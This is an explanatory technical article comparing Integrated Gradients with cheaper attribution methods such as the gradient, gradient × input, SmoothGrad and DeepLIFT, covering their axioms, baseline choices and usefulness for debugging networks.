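# Cheaper gradient-based alternatives to Integrated Gradients: what they give up, and when debugging justifies them

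## What attribution methods compute, and what Integrated Gradients guarantees

Feature attribution is a technique for explaining a single output of a trained neural network. It takes one input, such as a photograph, and one number the network computed from it, such as the score for the label "fireboat". It then gives each feature of the input a score meant to measure how much that feature contributed to the number. The features are pixels in a photograph, words or pieces of words in a sentence, and the entries on the form in a loan application. People usually display image attributions as heat maps. Engineers use attributions to learn what a network responds to, and often to find out why it goes wrong.

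Integrated Gradients (IG) is a widely used attribution method. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), along with a list of properties they thought any attribution method should have, and much of IG's reputation is based on that list. Its drawback is that it needs the network's gradient at many points, usually 20 to 300, while several other methods need it at only about one. Whether one of those methods is good enough for debugging depends on what the properties are and how much they matter in practice.

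### Gradients, and where they go flat

We treat the network as a function $F$ that takes $n$ input features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, each a number, and returns one number. A classifier returns a score for every label, but attribution deals with one score at a time. Computing the output from the input is called a forward pass. A backward pass then applies the chain rule from the output back to the input to compute the gradient, which consists of the partial derivative $\partial F / \partial x_i$ for each feature. This derivative is the rate at which the output would change if that feature changed slightly and the others stayed fixed. One backward pass computes all $n$ partial derivatives. Training a network requires the same computation, so every deep-learning library already implements it.

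For a linear model $F(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n$, the gradient is the list of weights. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* (the documentation of an open-source library of attribution methods) points out that multiplying each weight by its feature value gives that feature's total contribution to the output. Deep networks are not linear, so the gradient at one point can be a poor guide to how the output changes over a larger change in the input.

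Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network small enough to work out by hand. It has one input and one ReLU, the standard unit that returns its argument when positive and zero otherwise:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

This function equals $x$ below $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there upwards. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 2$, and only $x$ could have raised it. Yet the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, because the function is flat above $x = 1$, so an explanation based on that gradient gives $x$ no credit.

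This is called saturation. The output has stopped responding to a feature, so the gradient is near zero even though the feature matters. When a classifier's score for a label is already near its maximum, adding or removing one piece of evidence barely changes it, so gradients can be least informative where the network is most confident. Sundararajan and colleagues report that saturation makes gradients in real image networks concentrate on irrelevant features, and the fireboat is one of their examples.

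### Averaging the slope along a line

The toy function has a slope of 1 between 0 and 1, but not at the input. IG captures that slope by using the gradients along the whole stretch between a starting point and the input. The starting point, called the baseline and written $x'$, is an input that stands for "no signal". Some such point is hard to avoid. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause, and the baseline represents that absence. Their baseline for image networks is an all-black image. For text, it is a vector of zeros in place of each word's embedding, the list of numbers the network uses to represent the word.

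IG then moves in a straight line from baseline to input and scores feature $i$ as follows:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). The score is the output's average slope with respect to feature $i$ along the line (the integral) times the change in feature $i$ from baseline to input (the factor in front).

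Applied to the toy function with baseline 0 and input 2, the line consists of the points $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second half, so the average is ½, and

$$\mathrm{IG}(2) = (2 - 0) \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1,$$

which is the whole rise in the output.

That the answer came out equal to the rise is no accident, and it holds for any number of features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the short proof. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output as one moves along the line. By the chain rule, the rate at which $g$ changes is a sum with one term per feature, each term being that feature's slope times its distance $x_i - x_i'$. Adding up the changes of $g$ from start to finish gives the total change in output, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and adding up each feature's term separately gives that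 feature's IG score. Hence

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

Similarly, each small gain in height on a hiker's climb comes partly from moving north and partly from moving east, and the totals for the two directions add up to the height of the hill.

The proof requires the slopes to exist at almost every point of the line. Networks with ReLUs have creases where the slope jumps, and normally the line just crosses them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives an example where the line runs along a crease. For $F = \max(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the whole line lies on the crease, so IG is undefined. In practice, software also replaces the integral with a sum over finitely many points, so the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ only approximately. Sundararajan and colleagues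 recommend checking the total against this difference and using more points if the two are far apart.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues judge attribution methods by axioms, which are requirements that a method must meet for every network and every input. They chose axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that separated errors in the network from errors in the method. One could alter the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the output drops, but it may drop only because the altered picture resembles nothing in the training data. One could draw a box around the object and measure how much of the attribution falls inside, but the network may really be using the surroundings. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, for example, some of the attribution goes to the leaf. The same problem arises in debugging, since a strange heat map is evidence of a fault in the network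 only if the method did not produce the strangeness by itself. Below, $A_i$ is the score that a method gives feature $i$.

*Sensitivity* requires that if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score, because nothing else could have caused the change. The gradient fails this test on the toy function, but IG passes it.

*Completeness* means that the scores sum to the change in output: $\sum_i A_i = F(x) - F(x')$. The scores are then in the same units as the output, so one can say what share of it a group of features accounts for. Sundararajan and colleagues do this for a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given biological target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs together contributed −3%.

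*Implementation invariance* means that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. For example, $x$ can also be computed as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the input plays the same role in both forms. Large networks have more parameters than they need, so two training runs could in principle reach different weights that compute the same function. Any difference between their explanations would then come from the implementation. IG satisfies the axiom because it uses only gradients of $F$, which depend only on the function.

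*Linearity* means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, $aF + bG$, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. This matters for systems that average several networks, because the system's scores should be the average of the networks' scores. IG has this property because differentiation and integration are both linear.

*Dummy.* A feature that the function ignores scores zero. Without this, an engineer could spend days on a feature that has no effect. IG satisfies it because such a feature has zero slope everywhere, and the average of zeros is zero. (Sundararajan and colleagues call this axiom sensitivity(b), and the first one sensitivity(a).)

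IG also satisfies a few other axioms from the theoretical literature. Symmetry preservation requires equal scores for two features that are interchangeable in the function and have equal values in both the input and the baseline. Affine scale invariance requires that scores not depend on units, so a model rebuilt to take Celsius instead of Fahrenheit should yield the same scores for the same temperatures. Non-decreasing positivity rules out negative scores when moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value can never lower the output. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that IG is the only method that satisfies their axioms, but later authors found this claim faulty and repaired it with extra axioms.

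The Sensitivity axiom is weaker than its name suggests, because it covers only inputs that differ from the baseline in exactly one feature. A photograph differs from a black image in many thousands. When several features differ, IG can give zero attribution to a feature that the output depends on. The IG paper gives the example $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is the smaller value, so IG attributes the entire output to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, even though setting $x_2$ back to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

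Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that completeness implies sensitivity. This is true for IG, because the factor $x_i - x_i'$ gives zero attribution to every unchanged feature, so if only one feature changes, it receives the whole change in output. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that the implication fails for attribution methods in general. Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, not how it is divided among features, so a rule that always credited the whole change to the first feature would be complete but worthless.

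A commenter on *Interpretability*, a post in which the AI safety organisation Apollo Research recommends IG for studying the inside of networks, doubted that completeness is worth having. The commenter saw no sensible way to achieve it and no reason to care about the slope at the baseline. A reply tentatively argued that scores without some such bound hardly count as attributions. Whether completeness matters seems to depend on how the scores are used. They need to add up if someone wants to report that 46% of a prediction came from a given source, but probably not if the aim is only to find the top-ranked feature.

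### The baseline is part of the question

All these guarantees hold relative to a baseline, which someone has to choose. Sarpong and Commey use a two-feature example to show how the choice affects the result. Let $F = x_1 x_2$ and let the input be $(1,1)$. From the baseline $(0,0)$, IG gives each feature ½. From the baseline $(1,0)$, it gives 0 to the first and 1 to the second, since only the second has changed. Both results satisfy every axiom, and neither is wrong, because they explain the change in $F$ from different starting points. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts this dependence on a baseline as an advantage, because an explicit baseline records which comparison was made.

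With a black image as the baseline, a black pixel has $x_i - x_i' = 0$, so it scores zero whatever the network does with it. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that has to recognise a blackbird. The problem could be worse for debugging, because if a classifier had learned to use the black border in images from a certain scanner, the border pixels would still score zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the model's output is near zero, so that one can read the scores as dividing up the prediction itself. A near-zero output isn't enough on its own, because a tiny, carefully designed change can make a picture of a microscope score zero for "elephant", and attributions computed from that baseline would partly reflect that change. Other common choices are the average input, a blurred copy of the input, and examples drawn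 from the training data. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews methods that average IG over many baselines to depend less on any one of them.

Each choice of baseline has a drawback. An average may be a state that never occurs, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* points out for models of physical systems. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) found zeros unsuitable for networks that classify microscope slides of tissue, because a zero vector may carry an unintended meaning for the network. It used patches from the opposite class instead, comparing tumour slides with healthy ones. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats the baseline as a hyperparameter, a setting that the user must choose based on an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing.

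The choice of baseline can have a large effect on IG's results. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) ran IG on 500 images from ImageNet, a standard photo collection, with a common image classifier, ResNet18. On DiffID, a benchmark where higher scores are better, IG scored 0.16 with an all-zero image as the baseline, 0.27 with an average image and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the input. The paper proposes a rival to IG and may be biased toward showing that IG is fragile, but a near doubling from changing only the baseline is hard to dismiss. When IG is compared with a method that needs less compute, a difference that seems to come from the method may therefore come from the baseline.

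### What there is to debug

"Debugging" covers several jobs that have little in common. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) sort a classifier's faults by whether they come from the training data, the model itself, or the inputs it receives in use.

Two kinds of fault come from the training data. The first is a spurious correlation, where a pattern predicts the label in the training set but has nothing to do with the task. For example, if every bird in the training set appears against a blue sky, a network can learn that blue sky means bird. The attribution has to put weight on the background for a person to notice this fault. The second is wrong labels. An attribution can help with those only if it looks different for a mislabelled training example than it would have looked with the correct label.

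Faults in the model include corrupted weights, for example when a coding error resets some layers to random values. An attribution method that returns much the same picture before and after the reset can't help find it. Faults in use arise when the network receives unfamiliar inputs, either because the world differs from the training data or because someone prepared the inputs differently. Attributions can help find these faults only if they show some sign that the inputs are unfamiliar.

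Researchers who study networks' internals use attribution for a fifth job, finding the part of a network responsible for a behaviour. The same mathematics applies, with a layer's activations (the numbers it passes on) in place of input features. Captum distinguishes layer attribution, which scores the neurons of a layer by their contribution to the output, from neuron attribution, which scores input features by their effect on one chosen neuron. However, the baseline is harder to choose. Apollo Research considered zero and the average activation, and noted that the average of one layer is often not what the network computes from the average of the layer before, so scores would not add up from layer to layer. Apollo Research said it had no principled answer.

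These jobs may not need the same guarantees. An engineer checking whether a bird classifier depends on the sky needs the large scores to fall in the right region, but may not care whether the scores add up to a particular total. If the classifier is so confident that its output has saturated, the gradient may be near zero in that region, and sensitivity then becomes important. Comparing the contributions of two internal components requires scores on a common scale. For each alternative that uses less compute, the questions are which guarantees it drops and for which of these jobs that matters.

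## The gradient, gradient × input and SmoothGrad

The simplest alternative to IG is the gradient at the input itself. One forward pass and one backward pass give every feature its score,

$$A_i(x) = \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

and there is no baseline or step count to choose. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, call the resulting picture a sensitivity map. The name fits, because the score is the rate at which the output would change if the feature changed slightly. That is a different quantity from the feature's contribution to the output.

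Suppose a linear model values a house at 2,000 dollars per square metre plus 10,000 dollars per bathroom. The gradient is 2,000 for area and 10,000 for bathrooms, so bathrooms rank first. But in a house of 100 square metres with one bathroom, area contributes 200,000 dollars and the bathroom only 10,000. If the model takes square feet instead, the gradient for area drops to about 186, although every valuation stays the same. The gradient therefore breaks affine scale invariance. This does little harm with photographs, where all pixels share one scale. In a loan application, where one feature is an age and another an income, the ranking can depend on the choice of units.

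The gradient satisfies implementation invariance, dummy and linearity for the same reasons as IG. It also satisfies symmetry, because interchangeable features with equal values have equal slopes. It fails sensitivity and completeness because both compare the input with a baseline, and the slope at one point doesn't determine the output at another. The example function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, whose gradient is 0 at $x = 2$, is a counterexample to both.

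A heat map also depends on how signed scores map to colours. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures on ImageNet by dropping the sign. They suggest this is because the sign depends on context. For example, a ball gets negative gradients if it is dark on a bright background and positive ones if it is bright on a dark background. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. They also cap the scores at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels with very large gradients would otherwise make the rest of the map nearly black.

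### Multiplying by the input

Gradient × input turns the rate into an estimated contribution by multiplying it by the feature's value:

$$A_i(x) = x_i \, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

For the house, gradient × input gives the correct 200,000 and 10,000 dollars. For a deep network, it amounts to extending the tangent at $x$ back to zero and dividing up the predicted drop in output. If the function curves or flattens between zero and $x$, the prediction is wrong. On the example function, the score is $2 \times 0 = 0$, no better than the gradient's.

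The method is also the crudest possible version of IG. With a zero baseline, software approximates IG by sampling the gradient at $m$ points $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_m$ along the line:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx x_i \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F(\alpha_k x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

With $m = 1$ and $\alpha_1 = 1$, the only sample lies at the input, and the result is exactly gradient × input. The input is a bad place for the only sample if the output has saturated there, but moving the sample does not solve the problem. On the example function, one sample at $\alpha = \tfrac14$ gives a score of 2 and one at $\alpha = \tfrac34$ gives 0, while the correct value is 1.

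Gradient × input satisfies and violates the same axioms as the gradient, with zero as its baseline. The sum of its scores can be too high or too low. For $F = x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$, each feature gets 1, and the sum of 2 is twice the output. Rescaling a feature's units doesn't change its score, since 186 dollars per square foot times 1,076 square feet is still about 200,000 dollars. Shifting the zero point does change the score. If a model returns the temperature in Celsius, an input of 20 °C gets a score of 20. If the same model takes Fahrenheit, the input is 68, the slope is 5/9, and the score is 37.8. IG avoids this because the user converts the baseline along with the input, whereas gradient × input always uses the number zero, which is a different temperature on each scale.

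In images, multiplying by the input has the same side effect as using a black baseline in IG, because a feature whose value is zero scores zero whatever its gradient. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is zero, gradient × input will never highlight the ball, whereas a user of IG can at least pick another baseline. Many image networks receive pixels with the average of the training images already subtracted, in which case mid-grey pixels score zero instead of black ones. The plain gradient can give zero-valued pixels a nonzero score, so it's worth looking at whenever the suspected fault involves a dark region.

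Multiplying by the input can also add edges to the map that are not in the gradient, such as a boundary between black and white in the photograph. Gradient × input maps usually look sharper than gradient maps, but Smilkov and colleagues point out that it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the photograph.

### Networks without bias terms

There is one large family of networks on which gradient × input loses nothing. Each layer of a typical ReLU network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies the ReLU. The constants are the bias terms. If a network has none, doubling its input doubles the result of the matrix multiplication. The ReLU passes the doubling on, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(2z) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, and so does every later layer. The same is true of any positive factor $\alpha$:

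$$F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x).$$

Now differentiate both sides with respect to $x_i$. The chain rule produces a factor $\alpha$ on the left, which cancels the one on the right, and what remains is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

The gradient is constant along the ray from zero through $x$. IG with a zero baseline multiplies $x_i$ by the average of $\partial F/\partial x_i$ along that ray, which equals its value at $x$, so $\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i \, \partial F(x)/\partial x_i$. One backward pass therefore computes IG exactly, and the result satisfies completeness and IG's other axioms.

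Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove this and build networks that use it. Their proof also covers functions with $F(\alpha x) = \alpha^k F(x)$, where IG equals gradient × input divided by $k$. For $F = x_1 x_2$, $k$ is 2, so halving the two gradient × input scores of 1 gives the IG scores of ½.

Bias-free networks are not linear in general, since different inputs switch on different ReLUs and the gradient changes from one ray to the next. Gradient × input can still be complete for a nonlinear function. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1,3)$, the scores are 0 and 3, which add up to the output. Sarpong and Commey's statement that gradient × input is complete only for linear functions is therefore too narrow. Without bias terms, the output is a straight line along the ray from zero to the input, so it can't saturate on the way. The example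 function can rise and then go flat between 0 and 2 only because the constant 1 inside its ReLU is a bias term.

To test the effect of removing bias terms, Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without them. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels. They also compared gradient × input with IG pixel by pixel, expressing each difference as a percentage of the IG score.

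| Network | Accuracy with bias terms | Accuracy without | Gap to IG with bias terms | Gap without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 (variant) | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small gaps in the last column come from approximating IG's integral. The gaps for ordinary networks are large. An all-zero map would have a gap of exactly 100%, so by this measure gradient × input was hardly closer to IG than a map with no information. The measure exaggerates the difference, because pixels with IG scores near zero can contribute enormous percentages, and it doesn't show whether the two methods agree on the highest-scoring pixels. Still, it isn't safe to assume that gradient × input approximates IG in a network with bias terms.

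Hesse and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal, which is fair for VGG16. For ResNet-50, the error rate rises from 7.44% to 8.88%, an increase of about a fifth, which some users would not accept in exchange for a faster explanation. The researchers suspect that the network learns some form of averaging across layers that makes up for the missing constants. They do not claim the result holds for every network and advise checking first.

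They also blurred pixels on the bias-free AlexNet in the order given by the attributions. One test blurs the pixels with the least positive attributions first and measures how high the score for the correct label stays. IG with 128 steps and gradient × input both scored 7.38, while the plain gradient scored 3.87, close to the 3.81 for random attributions. Another test ignores the sign, blurs the pixels with the largest attributions first, and measures how much accuracy remains, so lower is better. The plain gradient scored 11.25, slightly better than the 11.68 of the other two methods, and random attributions scored 13.50. So the gradient's size helped find pixels the network relied on, but its sign barely helped show which pixels supported the label, as one would expect of a measure of sensitivity.

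The construction is seriously limited for debugging because it requires a new network. Deleting the bias terms from a trained network changes the function it computes, and training a bias-free one from scratch gives a different network that may not have the fault. Hesse and colleagues instead wanted to compute attributions at every step of training and penalise the network for relying on the wrong features. They tested this on health-survey records, using samples of 100 people to predict who would be alive ten years later, with a penalty that pushed the network to rely on few features. Expected Gradients, a relative of IG that draws its baselines and points on the path at random, needed about 32 gradients per example to match the result they got with one, and did slightly better with more. In a separate timing on ResNet-50, training with 32 gradients per example took about 130 times as long.

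The family is also limited to layers whose output scales by the same factor as their input, such as ReLUs and max pooling (keeping the largest value in each patch). This excludes sigmoids. It also excludes attention, the central operation of language models, because scaling its input changes the weights with which it mixes the words. The baseline has to be zero, and the output for an all-zero input is always zero. But the design also keeps the ranking of labels the same when an image's contrast is lowered, because this multiplies every score by the same factor. In the experiment, lower contrast left the bias-free AlexNet's accuracy unchanged and sharply reduced the ordinary one's.

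### SmoothGrad

For an existing network with bias terms, one could instead try to improve the gradient itself. Gradient maps of photographs look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over the image. Smilkov and colleagues consider two explanations. The scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision, in which case the map is accurate but hard to read. Or the gradient may fluctuate so sharply with small changes to the input that its value at any one input means little.

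They conjecture that the second is right, and offer one demonstration. They added random noise to an image, too faint for a person to notice, and moved from the original to the noisy version in small steps. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of a chosen pixel varied widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. Ordinary training doesn't force derivatives to vary smoothly, and in a ReLU network they jump at every crease.

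SmoothGrad averages the fluctuations out. It makes $n$ copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature of each copy, computes the gradient for each, and takes the mean:

$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20% of the input range (the largest value minus the smallest) gave the best pictures, though the ideal level varied between images. They saw little change beyond 50 samples. Adebayo and colleagues used 50 samples and 15% noise in their debugging tests. With 50 samples, SmoothGrad needs 50 backward passes, about as many as IG, while the gradient needs one. Using fewer samples reduces the compute but increases the sampling error. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis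 for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites a result that this error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so 12 samples leave about twice the error of 50.

Averaging over noisy copies of the input works with any attribution method, not just the gradient, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines SmoothGrad in that general form. Averaging IG over 50 noisy copies takes 50 times as much compute as running IG once. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) proposes to avoid sampling by using a fixed formula to soften the on–off switching of units such as ReLUs.

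Smilkov and colleagues relied on visual inspection to show that SmoothGrad's maps are better, and openly explained that they had no ground truth to measure against. In a random sample of 200 images, they judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of IG or the plain gradient, most clearly for objects on a uniform background. In pictures of two objects, such as a cat and a dog, they found that SmoothGrad separated the evidence for the two labels better.

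For debugging, both the lack of measurement and the criterion itself are problems. Smilkov and colleagues call a map "coherent" when, for instance, its highlights fall on the object and not on the background. If a bird classifier relies on the sky, an accurate map has to highlight the sky, and it would be judged less coherent for doing so. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which uses SmoothGrad to clean up its own maps, still calls it uncertain whether the noise reflects something the network has learned or a limitation of the method.

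### What the averaging computes

SmoothGrad has an exact description that does not depend on how its maps look. Define a blurred version of the network, whose output at $x$ is the average output of the original over noisy copies of $x$:

$$F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[F(x + \varepsilon)\big].$$

Under mild conditions, we can swap differentiation and averaging, so $\nabla F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}[\nabla F(x + \varepsilon)]$. SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side, so with enough samples it is the plain gradient of a slightly different function, the blurred model $F_\sigma$. As Sarpong and Commey note, this is true only if the gradients keep their signs when averaged. Many implementations take absolute values before averaging, and their result is not the gradient of any blurred model.

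*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a second description of SmoothGrad by relating it to LIME. LIME perturbs the input many times, records the outputs, and fits a linear model to them, without using gradients. The paper proves that a continuous version of LIME with the same Gaussian noise gives the same scores as SmoothGrad on average. Each score depends only on how strongly the output varies together with that feature across the noisy copies. The paper also proves that similar inputs get similar scores, which is an advantage over the plain gradient.

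SmoothGrad is the gradient of a blurred function that depends only on $F$, so it keeps implementation invariance. It also keeps dummy, linearity and symmetry for the same reasons as the plain gradient. These axioms hold for the exact average, but with 50 samples, two runs on the same network give slightly different scores unless they use the same noise. SmoothGrad fails completeness because it is still a slope near the input and has no baseline.

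SmoothGrad also fails Sensitivity, and the example function shows how little smoothing helps with saturation. If inputs range from 0 to 2, noise of 20%, the top of the recommended range, gives $\sigma = 0.4$. The slope is non-zero only below 1, so a noisy copy of the input 2 reaches it only if the noise is below $-1$. That is 2.5 standard deviations from the mean and has a probability of about 0.006. The slope there is 1, so the exact SmoothGrad score is also about 0.006. With 50 samples, there is a 73% chance that no copy reaches the slope and the score is exactly 0. At 10% noise, fewer than one copy in a million would reach it. Raising $\sigma$ to half the input range would increase the score to 0.16, but a photograph with that much noise is hard to recognise. Smoothing helps with saturation only if the noisy copies reach the sloped part of the function, which IG's path crosses by construction.

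The exact score in that example is not zero, but it can be when the input lies at a peak. Let $F = -(x-2)^2$, where $x$ is a pixel's brightness, and let the input be 2 and the baseline 0. The output rises from −4 at the baseline to 0 at the input, so IG gives the pixel a score of 4. The slope is positive for noisy copies to the left of the peak and negative for those to the right, and the average is 0. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) shows that, in general, if the noise is symmetric around the input, the average gradient depends only on the part of the function that rises as you move away from the input in one direction and falls as you move away in the other.

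The same paper analyses what the choice of $\sigma$ does, by decomposing the network's output into waves. A wave here is an oscillation of the output as one pixel's value changes; it has nothing to do with fine detail across the picture. Differentiation multiplies each wave by its frequency $\omega$, so a tiny but rapid wiggle can dominate the gradient. Gaussian noise then shrinks it by the factor $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$, which hits rapid waves hardest. Consider

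$$F(x_1, x_2) = \sin x_1 + 0.1 \sin 20x_2$$

at $(0,0)$. The second feature can never move the output by more than 0.1 from zero, but the gradient is 1 for the first feature and 2 for the second. With $\sigma = 0.1$, SmoothGrad gives about 1.0 and 0.27, and the ranking reverses.

In this case the smoothed ranking is more sensible, which supports the conjecture about meaningless fluctuations. The example also shows that the ranking depends partly on the noise level. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that a squared variant of SmoothGrad can give contradictory results when $\sigma$ changes, and they warn against adjusting it until the map looks right. They propose calculating the noise level from the network instead, or combining maps from several levels. An engineer without such a tool can at least fix the noise level before looking at the map, or check that a suspicious region stays highlighted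 at both 10% and 20% noise.

### Squares and variances

Two variants of SmoothGrad use the gradients of the noisy copies differently. SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance. Much of the interest in them comes from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where both did far better than ordinary SmoothGrad. Squaring prevents slopes of opposite sign from cancelling. For the peak $-(x-2)^2$ with $\sigma = 0.4$, both variants give 0.64 where SmoothGrad gives 0. Neither helps with saturation, and both stay at about 0.006 on the example function. Squaring also discards the sign and breaks linearity, so the scores for an average of several models are no longer the average of the models' scores.

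VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the input. In *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) expand both SmoothGrad and VarGrad in powers of $\sigma$. They find that the expansion for VarGrad doesn't include the gradient at the input, only higher derivatives, which describe how the slope changes. A linear model has the same slope at every noisy copy, so the variance is zero and VarGrad gives every feature a score of zero, including those that determine the output. A high VarGrad score suggests that the network's response to a feature varies near the input, but a low score doesn't show that the feature is unimportant.

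Seo and colleagues also conclude that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient, contrary to its inventors. For one feature, their expansion is

$$\mathrm{SG}(x) \approx F'(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} F'''(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8} F^{(5)}(x) + \dots,$$

and they see no smoothing term in it. But this series is what a Gaussian blur of $F'$ looks like when one writes it out in powers of $\sigma$, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The expansion is also a poor guide to ReLU networks, whose higher derivatives are zero wherever they exist. On the example function at $x = 2$, every term is 0 and the true value is 0.006.

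The name SmoothGrad-Squared has two definitions. Mehrpanah and colleagues use it for the mean of the squared gradients, while Adebayo and colleagues use it for the square of the mean gradient. The square of the mean ranks features in the same order as the absolute value of ordinary SmoothGrad, and it is still zero at the peak. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) adds versions that multiply by the input, with or without squaring, which bring back the black-pixel problem. Anyone comparing published results for these variants has to check the formula.

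## DeepLIFT and other methods that change the backward pass

SmoothGrad misses the contribution of a saturated feature unless its noisy copies of the input happen to reach the region where the function slopes. DeepLIFT captures this contribution with one backward pass because it compares the network's activations on the input with its activations on a baseline. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) run the network forwards on both and record every unit's activation. A modified backward pass then carries the differences from the output back to the input features.

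### Differences in place of slopes

For any unit $t$, let $\Delta t$ be its activation on the input minus its activation on the baseline. DeepLIFT assigns each earlier unit $x$ a contribution $C_{\Delta x \Delta t}$, which is the part of $\Delta t$ that it puts down to $\Delta x$. The multiplier is this contribution per unit of change in $x$:

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x}.$$

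A derivative is the same kind of ratio for an infinitely small step, whereas the multiplier covers the whole step from the baseline. Multipliers also combine like derivatives. If $x$ affects $z$ through hidden units $y_1, y_2, \dots$, then

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta z} = \sum_j m_{\Delta x \Delta y_j}\, m_{\Delta y_j \Delta z}.$$

Software can therefore compute the multipliers by backpropagation, using them in place of derivatives. The score of feature $i$ is its multiplier times $x_i - x_i'$.

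DeepLIFT uses different rules to compute multipliers for different kinds of layers. The *Linear rule* covers weighted sums $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, where the multiplier of $x_i$ is its weight $w_i$. The bias $b$ is the same in both forward passes, so it drops out of the difference. The *Rescale rule* covers functions of a single number, such as the ReLU or the sigmoid, and sets the multiplier to $\Delta y / \Delta x$. When $\Delta x$ is too close to zero to divide by safely, the rule uses the derivative instead. Under both rules, the contributions to a unit add up to that unit's change, and the chain rule extends this property to the output. DeepLIFT therefore satisfies completeness, which Shrikumar and colleagues call summation-to-delta.

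For the example function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ with baseline 0 and input 2, the argument of the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore $(-1)/(-2) = \tfrac12$, although its derivative at the input is 0. The linear steps before and after the ReLU each have a multiplier of −1, so the multiplier for $x$ is $\tfrac12$. The score for $x$ is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, which equals the whole rise in the output, as with IG.

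Comparing with a baseline also helps when features carry redundant evidence, where removing one feature at a time can mislead. For example, both gradients of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ are 0 at $(1,1)$, and setting either feature to 0 leaves the output at 1, so neither feature seems to matter. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, Rescale gives each of them ½. A classifier that had learned to recognise a label from either of two watermarks would behave like this, and an engineer who erased one watermark at a time would conclude that it used neither.

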